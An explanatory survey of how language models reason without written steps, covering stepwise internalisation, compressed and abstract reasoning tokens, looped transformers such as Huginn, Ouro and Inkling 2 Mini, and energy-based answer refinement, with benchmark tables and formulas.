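Implicit chain of thought means training a model on written steps so that it can later answer without them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the first version, in which a teacher model writes its steps and a second network learns to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced stepwise internalisation, a simpler method that worked better. It trains a model on full written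 solutions, then removes the steps from the front, a few tokens at a time, as fine-tuning continues.

The example is 12 × 34, with all digits written in reverse order to make them easier to predict. The working is 12 × 4 = 48 (written 8 4) plus 12 × 30 = 360 (written 0 6 3), and the answer is 408 (written 8 0 4).

| Stage | Working the model must still write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
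| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

If the working has $m$ tokens $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ and $s$ of them are gone, the loss for question $x$ and answer $y$ is

$$-\log P(z_{s+1}, \ldots, z_m,\, y \mid x)$$

Each deletion disrupts training because it changes the task the model has been fitted to. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights, also keeps running statistics that no longer apply after a deletion, so Deng and colleagues reset them each time. About 2 per cent of the time, they also deleted more tokens than the schedule required, which gave the model some early practice at the next stage. On seven-digit numbers, deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data worked less well than deleting eight.

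The table shows the percentage of products that GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, got exactly right.

| Digits in each number | Typical tokens of working | Written CoT | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 74 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 148 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 246 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

The 2023 method got 97 per cent right with four digits but only 10 per cent with five. With nine digits, the internalised model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out its steps. With 11 digits, it could no longer internalise all the steps, but a version that still wrote some of them got over 70 per cent right at four times the speed of full written reasoning.

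Unlike multiplication, word problems don't follow the same procedure every time. On the grade-school test GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68 per cent with written steps, 51 after internalisation and 38 when trained on answers only. Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from internalisation, scoring 31 per cent, compared with 28 when trained on answers only and 74 with written steps.

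### Why deleted steps still help

Written steps store intermediate results while the model answers, and during training they also show it what to compute. Stepwise internalisation keeps this guidance without the storage. Two proofs from 2026 show how much the guidance can matter for parity, a function that transformers can represent but struggle to learn.

In the version studied, the input has n bits, and the label gives the parity of a secret subset of k of them. A guess that gets all but one of the secret bits right does no better than chance, so training on answers alone gets no signal from partly correct guesses. Written steps break the problem into pairs. With 16 secret bits, the first eight steps give the parities of eight pairs, the next four combine those results in pairs, the next two combine those four, and the last step gives the answer.

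Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, delete the steps one whole level of this tree at a time. Their schedule hides none of the steps at first, then 8, then 12, then 14. That takes four stages, compared with 15 when steps are deleted one by one. In general it needs log₂ k stages instead of k − 1, or ten instead of 1,023 for 1,024 secret bits. This shortens only training, because the finished model answers in one pass under either schedule. They also prove that the number of training examples needed grows only as a power of n, and a four-layer model reached 100 per cent accuracy on 30 bits with 16 of them secret.

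The proof relies on a setup that makes the task much easier to learn. Huang and colleagues fix in advance which layer handles each level of the tree, restrict attention to lower levels, and round the attention weights to whole numbers after each update. The model still has to learn which bits are secret. Huang and colleagues also leave zeros where the deleted steps were, so the trained model has k − 1 empty positions to compute in, much like filler tokens.

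*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer model whose steps are removed one at a time, with no empty positions left in their place. The model has a built-in function that outputs 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones, so it only has to learn which bits to add.

They trained ordinary transformers to keep a running total that wraps around at some number n, as hours do on a clock, for 15 to 25 steps. The models failed to learn this from final answers alone but learned it from written steps. Internalisation often worked too, even with a single layer, so the model can't have been using one layer for each step it used to write. For a fixed number of parameters, making the model wider helped more than making it deeper.

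Internalised models were much less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When Tsilivis and colleagues skewed the inputs towards certain totals, models that wrote their steps stayed nearly as accurate, but many internalised ones failed. In the training runs they plot, accuracy on such inputs fell progressively as the written tokens disappeared. They suggest that the model replaces the step-by-step rule with a shortcut that fits its training data. Totals that wrap around at a prime number were also harder to internalise, possibly because a model can't split counting to 11 into smaller counts, as it can split counting to 12 into counting to 3 and counting to 4.

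### Keeping a few vectors

Deng and colleagues remove the written steps without replacing them. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (Cheng and Van Durme, 2024) replaces them with a small sample of the hidden states they would have produced. For each training solution, Cheng and Van Durme run the full trace through the model and select 5 or 10 per cent of its positions. They train one set of added weights to generate the hidden states at those positions, one after another, from the question alone, and a second set to answer from those states.

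They tested this on GSM8K with Llama 2 7B, using the roughly 9,000 solutions that come with the dataset.

| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 0.33 |
| Pause tokens, 10% of trace length | 9.9% | 0.37 |
| Vectors, 5% of trace length | 15.1% | 0.49 |
| Vectors, 10% of trace length | 17.9% | 0.78 |
| Full written trace | 31.5% | 8.10 |

Ten-to-one compression therefore kept about 40 per cent of the accuracy gained by writing out the steps, in a tenth of the time. Most of the loss seems to come from generating the vectors rather than from having so few. When Cheng and Van Durme supplied the true hidden states from the selected positions, each of which was computed from all the text before it, the model answered as well as it did from the full trace. Generating more vectors stopped helping at about 20 per cent of the trace's length, probably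 because errors in each vector carry over to the next.

Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KaVa*, a method from Qualcomm, compress the key-value cache instead. As in CODI, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher reads a full written solution and fills its cache. In every layer and attention head, a scoring rule then keeps 24 entries, favouring those that the answer attends to and those that don't duplicate others. The student produces 24 latent vectors and learns to give them matching keys and values:

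$$L_{KV} = \frac{1}{2M}\left(\lVert \text{sg}[\tilde{K}_T] - K_S \rVert_p^p + \lVert \text{sg}[\tilde{V}_T] - V_S \rVert_p^p\right)$$

Here $M$ is 24, $\tilde{K}_T$ and $\tilde{V}_T$ are the teacher's remaining keys and values, and $K_S$ and $V_S$ are the student's. The exponent $p$ is 1 or 2, and sg again means that training updates only the student. KaVa adds this loss to CODI's matching at the position just before the answer, so the student gets guidance on every vector as well as on the end result. KaVa also saves time by revising all 24 vectors together in three passes instead of generating them one by one.

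These are the GSM8K scores in per cent. The training solutions were either bare equations or full sentences.

| Model | Solutions | Written CoT | No CoT | CODI | KaVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | equations | 50.6 | 31.5 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | sentences | 48.5 | 31.5 | 20.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | equations | 61.6 | 30.9 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sentences | 53.2 | 33.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 |
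| Llama 3.2 3B | equations | 73.2 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | sentences | 68.4 | 41.7 | 55.9 | 60.0 |

KaVa scored 4 to 8 points below written reasoning in five of the six rows and 2.5 points above it in the other. Its lead over CODI doesn't hold in every comparison. On SVAMP, the simpler arithmetic test, the 3B model trained on sentences scored 66.1 with KaVa and 70.1 with CODI.

Across all its tests, KaVa needed 62 to 92 per cent fewer forward passes than written reasoning, but only part of that reduction comes from compression. Most of the equation traces are short enough to fit whole into 24 entries, so the reduction there comes from producing the vectors in only three passes. Reasoning written in sentences does get compressed, by about three to one for the 3B model, which took about 75 passes to write out its reasoning and answer, roughly 70 of them for the reasoning that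 the 24 vectors replace.

### A codebook learned from written steps

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compresses text into discrete codes. An encoder turns each block of 16 tokens into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest of 1,024 vectors in a learned codebook. A decoder learns to rebuild the 16 tokens from the code and the question. Each code then becomes a new token in the language model's vocabulary.

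The model trains on solutions that begin in codes and end in words. The codes replace a random amount of text, from none to 256 tokens, so a long solution might open with eight codes in place of its first 128 tokens. After fine-tuning on maths problems, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters averaged 17.8, 28.1 and 37.9 per cent on seven maths tests, compared with 14.1, 25.2 and 33.4 per cent for written reasoning. Although each code replaces 16 tokens, outputs were only 17 per cent shorter on average, because most of each solution was still in words.

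The 8B model's average fell to 15.0 per cent when Su and colleagues replaced the whole trace with codes at once, and to 15.8 per cent when they did it in stages. They think the words left in a partly coded trace help the model connect the new codes to the language it already knows. Stepwise internalisation also did badly on these tests, averaging 18.3 per cent with the same model.

Random mixing worked better here than a gradual schedule. Tsilivis and colleagues found something similar on their counting task, where training on traces of every length at once, with a hint about each trace's length, was often enough to teach a model both to answer directly and to write out its steps.

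### A vocabulary with no text behind it

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) uses reasoning tokens that don't correspond to any particular text. Its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens with random embeddings to a model that can already follow instructions. Before answering, the model writes only these tokens, up to 128 of them. The IBM team trained the model in two stages.

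The first is a warm-up of three rounds, each with two parts:

1. The model sees the question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so whatever the answer needs from the solution has to pass through the abstract tokens. In the first round the string is random, and in later rounds the model generates it.
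2. The written solution disappears. The model generates abstract tokens from the question alone, then trains on that string followed by the correct answer.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each question, the model makes $K$ attempts, and another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scores them. Attempt $k$, with score $R_k$, gets the advantage

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)}$$

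Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely, both the abstract ones and the words of the answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8 per cent with the warm-up and reinforcement learning together, compared with 88.0 with the warm-up alone and 82.0 with reinforcement learning alone.

The table compares this model with one trained on written reasoning with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to general requests. HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

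| Test | Written CoT: score | Tokens | Abstract tokens: score | Tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 | 11.6× |
| AlpacaEval | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 | 2.2× |
| HotpotQA | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 | 4.3× |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 | 7.9× |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 | 2.7× |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B scored 94.6 per cent with abstract tokens, using one-eleventh as many tokens as written reasoning, which scored 95.0. Granite 4.0 Micro, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters, scored slightly higher with abstract tokens than with written reasoning, 74.4 against 73.8.

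The token counts include the answer as well as the reasoning. On AIME, the hardest test, the model could write at most 128 abstract tokens, so at least 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens were ordinary text, presumably including much written working. Abstract tokens therefore shortened the written reasoning there but didn't replace it. Ramji and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode, so the results don't show how abstract tokens compare with the long traces that mode produces.

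It is also unclear how much of the MATH-500 score depends on the new symbols. Qwen3-8B reached 88.6 per cent with stepwise internalisation and 85.8 per cent after fine-tuning on answers alone, both without reinforcement learning. The finished model does depend on the symbols, since shuffling them cut its score from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, about where it was before this training. Results also improved as the vocabulary grew from one symbol to about 64, then levelled off or declined. A single-symbol vocabulary is equivalent to a trained filler token, so having different symbols to choose from seems to help beyond providing extra positions.

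### What discrete symbols make easier

A model gives each symbol a probability, as it does with words, so it can sample the varied attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Soft tokens required added noise to produce this variety. Developers can also cap the length of a symbol sequence and log it like any other output.

Someone monitoring the model can't tell from the log what the abstract tokens mean. During reinforcement learning, one token, labelled F, became much more common than the others, and the token frequencies came to resemble those of words in natural language, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses tokens for recurring concepts, but frequencies alone don't show which concept a token stands for.

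Su and colleagues' codes are easier to translate because their decoder can turn them back into text, and they offer this as an answer to safety concerns. But each code replaces 16 tokens and, as one of 1,024 options, carries at most 10 bits. Ordinary prose took about three bits per token in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, or nearly 50 for 16 tokens, so the decoder probably has to guess much of the wording from the question and the neighbouring codes. The decoder also learned from text written by people or other models, so its output shows what a code stood for in that text, but the language model may use the code differently.

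## How does running the same layers again add reasoning?

A looped transformer can do a longer calculation without writing anything or storing more weights, because each pass through its repeated layers builds on the results of the previous one. On problems that need many steps but little knowledge, a few looped layers work almost as well as a deep stack of different ones. Looping doesn't help a model store more facts. Most looped language models still write out their reasoning, so looping usually adds computation to each written token rather than replacing the written steps.

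### Reusing layers

The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied one layer repeatedly, whereas an ordinary transformer has a stack of layers with different weights. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) describes two later designs. ALBERT shared weights across its layers to make the model smaller. Deep equilibrium models solved directly for the state that another pass would leave unchanged, instead of running a set number of passes.

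Sharing weights between passes reduces storage but not computation. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. It stores the weights of 22 layers but does about as much computation as a 44-layer model and needs as large a key-value cache, because each layer computes new keys and values on the second pass. When its developers used one cache for both passes, the model got worse. A third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

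Other models loop only the middle of the stack. One of them is Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They chose the middle because earlier studies had found that the first and last layers of ordinary models behave differently from the rest, while the middle layers are largely interchangeable. Huginn has two entry layers $P$, a core $R$ of four layers that runs $r$ times, and two exit layers $C$:

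$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $e$ is the entry layers' output for that text, $s_i$ is the state after pass $i$, and $p$ gives the probabilities for the next token. The first state, $s_0$, is random noise.

With r passes through the core, a token therefore goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. That is 8 layers with one pass and 132 with 32 passes, although the model stores only 8. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 2 billion. With 32 passes, each token takes roughly as much computation as in an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

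### Keeping the loop on the problem

Huginn's core receives $e$ again on every pass, which is called input injection. The sum-and-product problem (sum 10, product 21) shows why this helps. One way to find the larger number is to start with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replace it with 10 − 21/x. Every step needs the 10 and the 21 as well as the latest guess. Starting from 5, the guesses become 5.8, 6.38, 6.71 and 6.87, and starting from 9, they become 7.67, 7.26 and 7.11. Both sequences approach 7.

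Nobody has shown that Huginn's core follows such a simple procedure, but Geiping and colleagues give the same reason for feeding the input into every pass. If the input entered only at the start, the outcome would depend entirely on the starting state. They begin from random noise to encourage the core to reach the same final state from any starting point. They also tried giving the core the pass number, but this interfered with that convergence, and the resulting models couldn't run for more passes than in training.

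The number of passes varies during training, so that the model learns to give usable predictions after few passes or many. For each small batch of text, Geiping and colleagues draw it at random in two steps:

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\log \bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\; \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \text{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1$$

With their settings, $\bar{r} = 32$ and $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$, about half the draws are 29 or lower, but a few are much higher.

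Training on those long runs would normally take a lot of memory, because the system has to store the intermediate results of every pass to trace errors back through them. Huginn uses truncated backpropagation, which traces errors back through only the last eight passes, however many were run. The entry layers still learn because their output enters each of those eight passes. Earlier passes improve too, since they use the same weights.

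*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) explains why ignoring the earlier passes does little harm. The closer the state gets to a fixed point, where another pass would change nothing, the less it matters how it got there. In the example, 7 is a fixed point, and the early guesses make no difference once the sequence is close to it. Ma also made two changes to Huginn's recipe. The first lets the model learn how to spread training over different numbers of passes, and the second removes the part of the state that could amplify or cancel the injected input. Each change made models with 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters better at predicting text.

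### Reasoning gains without more memory

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested how far looping can replace extra layers. They compared a deep model with two single-layer models, one run once and the other looped to the same depth as the deep model, on three kinds of problem. In the first, the model adds up a list of three-digit numbers. In the second, it finds an earlier occurrence of the last letter in a string, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this many times. In the third, it solves linked equations in which all arithmetic wraps around at 7. The models had to answer immediately, and the table shows the percentage they got right.

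| Problem | Deep model, no loops | One layer, run once | One layer, looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 100.0 (12 layers) | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 passes) |
| 32 jumps through a string | 99.6 (6 layers) | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 passes) |
| Linked equations | 73.2 (8 layers) | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 passes) |

The looped layer matched the deep model almost exactly while storing between a sixth and a twelfth as many layers. On the equations, accuracy rose from 24.5 per cent with one pass to 52.3 with two, 69.9 with four and 73.2 with eight. Six passes are enough for 32 jumps, presumably because the model combines jumps in pairs, as in the doubling method for finding routes through a graph.

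These problems require almost no knowledge, so Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The ordinary model had 24 layers and a billion parameters. The looped ones had 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers and ran them enough times to reach a depth of 24. All the looped models were worse than the ordinary one at predicting text, and they fell further behind on questions that test memorised facts. But they came much closer on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better.

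Each doubling of the number of passes added about the same number of points to accuracy, with larger gains on reasoning tasks. Saunshi and colleagues also trained ordinary models with a penalty that pushed their layers to be similar. This improved reasoning without making text prediction worse, so some of the benefit of repeating layers is available without strict weight sharing.

Huginn shows a similar difference between tasks. As the number of passes increased, its scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, soon levelled off, while its scores on GSM8k kept rising for longer. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics. They had enough compute for only one large training run, so it is unclear how much of Huginn's ability comes from this unusual data.

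*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* introduces the Ouro models, which were trained on nearly ten times as much data, 7.7 trillion tokens. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their whole stack of layers four times. On most benchmarks, they match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. This saves memory but not computation, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much work as one pass through 10 billion.

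The Ouro team tested storing facts separately from using them. Small models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter whether or not they looped, but the looped ones were much better at tasks that combine several facts. This fits with Saunshi and colleagues' results: the weights hold the model's knowledge, and extra passes give the model more chances to work with it.

### When to stop

Every extra pass adds to the time each token takes and, as *LoopCoder-v2 (2026)* points out, normally enlarges the cache. Easy tokens may not need many passes. The Universal Transformer could already vary the number of passes for each position. After each pass, a small trained function gave every position a halting probability, and a position stopped once its probabilities added up to more than a threshold.

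Ouro uses a related method. After pass $t$, a gate reads the hidden state and gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, assuming the model hasn't already stopped. The overall probability of stopping at pass $t$ is then

$$p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

and whatever probability is left goes to the last pass. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three passes.

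| Pass | Gate | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | none | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The model stops at the first pass where the running total reaches the user's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops after the third pass, and with 0.3, it stops after the second.

The model makes a prediction after every pass, and its training loss averages the errors of these predictions, weighted by the gate's probabilities $p(t)$. Later passes usually predict better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then get more training and improve further, until the gate always chooses the last pass. To prevent this, Ouro's training loss includes a term that rewards spreading the probability over several passes.

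In a second stage, the team freezes the rest of the model and trains the gate to continue if the latest pass reduced the error by more than a small amount. The target for continuing is

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

where $I$ is the reduction in error, or zero if there was none. A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. No reduction gives 0.44, so the gate learns to lean towards stopping after one useless pass, without being sure of it. Raschka points out that the released code runs all four passes anyway before choosing which output to use, so stopping early doesn't save any time there.

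A model that approaches a fixed point can use a simpler test and stop when a pass hardly changes anything. In the sum-and-product example, starting from 5, the first five passes change the value by 0.80, 0.58, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.07. A rule that stops at the first change below 0.1 would end after the fifth pass, at 6.94. Geiping and colleagues report that models like Huginn can vary their computation from token to token without the special tuning that ordinary models need.

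LoopFormer lets the user choose how many passes to run, up to a maximum. Ciccone and colleagues designed it this way because looped models trained at one fixed number of passes do badly at others. They treat the passes as steps from time 0 to time 1, and on each pass they give the model its current time and step size. If the maximum is eight passes, a full run uses steps of 1/8, and a user who wants only four passes sets each step to 1/4.

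During training, LoopFormer runs its looped layers for the full number of passes and also for a smaller, random number. A consistency loss pulls the result of the shorter run towards that of the full run. LoopFormer also gives the layers information about which pass they are on, which conflicts with Geiping and colleagues' finding that the core shouldn't receive it. However, LoopFormer never has to run for more passes than it did in training.

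The main LoopFormer model has three layers and was trained on 25 billion tokens. The table compares it with a plain looped model and two ordinary ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers applied | Perplexity | Average accuracy, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 9.49 | 45.3 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 9.98 | 44.9 |
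| Plain loop | 3 | 24 | 10.91 | 42.9 |
| LoopFormer | 3 | 24 | 10.28 | 44.8 |

LoopFormer clearly improves on the plain loop. The ordinary 12-layer model does slightly better than LoopFormer and uses half the computation, but it stores four times as many layers.

### Letting the loop look back

In most looped models, each pass receives only the latest state and the injected input, so it can use earlier results only if that state still contains them. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory that lets a token, at each looped layer, attend to its own states from up to three earlier passes. It loops three middle layers of pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and leaves all the original weights unchanged.

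RecurTrace also learns when to stop. During training, Wang and colleagues decode each example after different numbers of passes and record whether any deeper run had a noticeably lower error. A small network then learns to predict from the current state whether any later pass will help, whereas Ouro's gate learns from whether the last pass helped.

They compared several stopping rules on MathQA, a set of maths word problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that answered without written steps.

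| Rule | Accuracy | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 pass | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| Always 2 passes | 54.7% | 2.0 |
| Always 8 passes | 53.6% | 8.0 |
| Always 16 passes | 47.5% | 16.0 |
| Stop when confident | 54.1% | 5.6 |
| RecurTrace | 56.9% | 2.0 |

More passes can hurt performance. With sixteen passes, twice the maximum used in training, the model did worse than with one. Two older methods that penalise extra passes always stopped after the first pass.

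Most of RecurTrace's gain over a single pass comes from requiring at least two passes, because without this rule its stopping network usually stopped after one. With the rule, it averaged 2.04 passes, so it can have used more than two on at most about 4 per cent of the questions. It still got 53 more of the 2,400 questions right than a fixed two passes did, so the extra passes must often have gone to questions where they helped. Choosing the best number of passes for each question with hindsight would have given 61.0 per cent. On a wider set of tests, RecurTrace beat versions of the same models fine-tuned without loops, by 0.6 points at the smallest size and 3.4 at the largest.

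*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) goes further with one version that passes no state from loop to loop at the same position. Each loop starts again from the token's embedding and gets earlier results through the keys and values that the previous loop stored at earlier positions. Because a loop doesn't depend on the previous loop at the same position, the model can generate text with a single pass per token. After training on 400 billion tokens, a related version with 3 billion parameters scored 2.1 points higher on ten tasks than OLMo3, a model without loops. In a speed test with much smaller models, the two designs took almost the same time.

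### Inkling 2 Mini

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight looped model, on 20 November 2026. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and each token uses only a few. Of its 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion are active for any one token. The model takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good laptop.

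Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once and the middle two run three times, as Constantin reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026), so a token goes through 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layers. Each extra pass reuses about a billion parameters, bringing the total to 5.4 billion parameter uses per token. During training, the lab removed two-thirds of the model's experts and retrained it on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model. In the lab's own tests, a version without loops cost 7.5 per cent less to train but needed 140 per cent more computation at run time to match the looped one.

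The lab also released a research version that can vary how many times it runs its middle layers. Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026) lists its scores, in per cent, beside those of Inkling 2 Mini. DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified test programming, BrowseComp tests finding obscure facts on the web, and MMMU Pro tests answering questions about images.

| Test | Research version, 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes | Inkling 2 Mini, 3 passes |
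|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 0.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| BrowseComp | 29.4 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| MMMU Pro | 63.6 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 74.9 |

Most of the improvement comes by the third pass. The jump from 0.7 to 47.4 per cent on DeepSWE exaggerates the value of looping because the model learned to rely on several passes. Its one-pass score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model built for one pass would do.

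According to Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Mini scored higher on DeepSWE than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. It did about as well as other models of its size on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Extra passes didn't improve the research version's scores on that test or on several others that depend on stored facts, but they did help with tasks involving long documents. So the split between reasoning and memory that Saunshi and colleagues found in models with a billion parameters also appears in a much larger one.

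### Loops alongside written steps

A model can combine loops with written steps. Inkling 2 Mini applies 48 layers per token, counting repeats, so over 50 written tokens it can apply 2,400 layers in sequence, compared with 1,200 if it ran each layer once.

In Huginn, repeating the layers has not matched writing out the reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought (2025)* found that when Huginn was told to answer GSM8K problems directly, it did far worse than when it wrote out its reasoning, even if the direct answers were given more passes through the layers. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9 or 38.1 per cent, depending on the scoring method. RecurTrace does skip the written steps, but Wang and colleagues used MathQA for their main comparison partly because direct answers to GSM8K problems scored low at the model size they used.

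Developers of larger looped models have therefore kept written chains of thought. Ouro's team fine-tuned the pretrained model on reasoning examples to make Ouro-Thinking. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses loops too, and Raschka describes it as still a reasoning model that produces written traces.

Inkling 2 Mini used an average of about 152,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' general test of intelligence, according to *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B reached the same score with about 110,000. Artificial Analysis estimates that Inkling still needed about 2.8 times less computation, because it uses far fewer parameters per token. Loops can replace some of the written reasoning. In the research version, the chain of thought became shorter as Thinking Machines added passes.

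## Can a model reason by revising a whole draft answer?

A model can start with a rough draft of the whole answer and revise it over many rounds, instead of writing it from left to right. This works very well on puzzles such as Sudoku, where every part of the answer constrains the others, and networks with only a few million parameters can learn to solve them this way. So far it has not made models better at ordinary reasoning in language. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which revises text in blocks, is much faster than the left-to-right model it started from but scores lower on maths, science and coding.

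### Lowering an energy

An energy-based model takes a question $x$ and a candidate answer $y$ and outputs a single number, the energy, which is low when the two fit together. To answer a question, it starts from a random candidate and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y - \alpha\,\frac{\partial E_\theta(x, y)}{\partial y}$$

The fraction is the slope of the energy with respect to the answer, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update changes only the answer and leaves the network's weights $\theta$ fixed.

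In the sum-and-product problem (sum 10, product 21), let $y$ be one of the numbers, so the other is $10 - y$. A suitable energy is

$$E(y) = \big(y(10-y) - 21\big)^2$$

which is zero when the product is right. This energy is written by hand, whereas a real model has to learn one from examples. With a first guess of 6 and a step size of 0.02, the descent goes as follows.

| Step | Draft $y$ | Energy | Slope | Next draft |
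|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 9.00 | −12.0 | 6.24 |
| 2 | 6.24 | 6.06 | −12.2 | 6.48 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 3.23 | −10.7 | 6.70 |
| 4 | 6.70 | 1.25 | −7.6 | 6.85 |
| 5 | 6.85 | 0.34 | −4.3 | 6.94 |

Later drafts approach 7, and a first guess of 4 leads to 3 in the same way. A first guess of exactly 5 never changes, even though its energy is 16, because the slope is zero at the top of the hump between the two solutions. With a step size above about 0.06, the drafts overshoot 7 and never settle there.

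Adding random noise can free a draft that is stuck, and so can restarting from a different draft. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes two uses of extra computation: taking more steps to refine each candidate, and restarting more times to produce more candidates. With more restarts, the model picks the candidate with the lowest energy.

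The overview also describes building the energy for a new problem out of small parts. For example, a network can learn the single rule that a row of a chessboard must hold one queen. To place eight queens, a solver then adds up a term for every row, column and diagonal and lowers the total. Another method in the overview, an energy-based solver called IRED, starts with a smooth version of the energy and moves to sharper ones. It solved harder Sudoku puzzles than those it was trained on.

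### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. In their language models, the candidate starts as a random set of probabilities for the next token. So these models revise their guess at each token, but still write from left to right. Training runs a few steps of descent, compares the result with the correct token, and traces the error back through every step. This requires computing slopes of slopes, so training takes a lot of computation.

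As Gladstone and colleagues increased the data, model size and other quantities, the energy-based models improved up to 35 per cent faster than a standard transformer, but they started well behind. At equal size, an energy-based model took 6.66 times as much training compute as a transformer. *Transformers Energized*, a summary of the work, reports that it needed about ten times as much compute to reach the same perplexity, and that its perplexity then improved 3 per cent faster for each further unit of compute. An energy-based model would therefore overtake the transformer only if that small advantage lasted far beyond 800 million parameters, the largest size tested.

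Extra computation at answer time improved perplexity by as much as 29 per cent on text unlike the training data. The model used it to take more steps per token and to generate several candidates, keeping the one with the lowest energy. The ordinary transformer gained nothing because it makes one pass per token and these models were too small to benefit from writing out their reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that minimizing an energy works better than a written chain of thought.

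The gains also depended on how the models were trained. On a bracket-matching test, the combined gain was 18.7 per cent when training varied the step size at random, and 0.2 per cent when it didn't.

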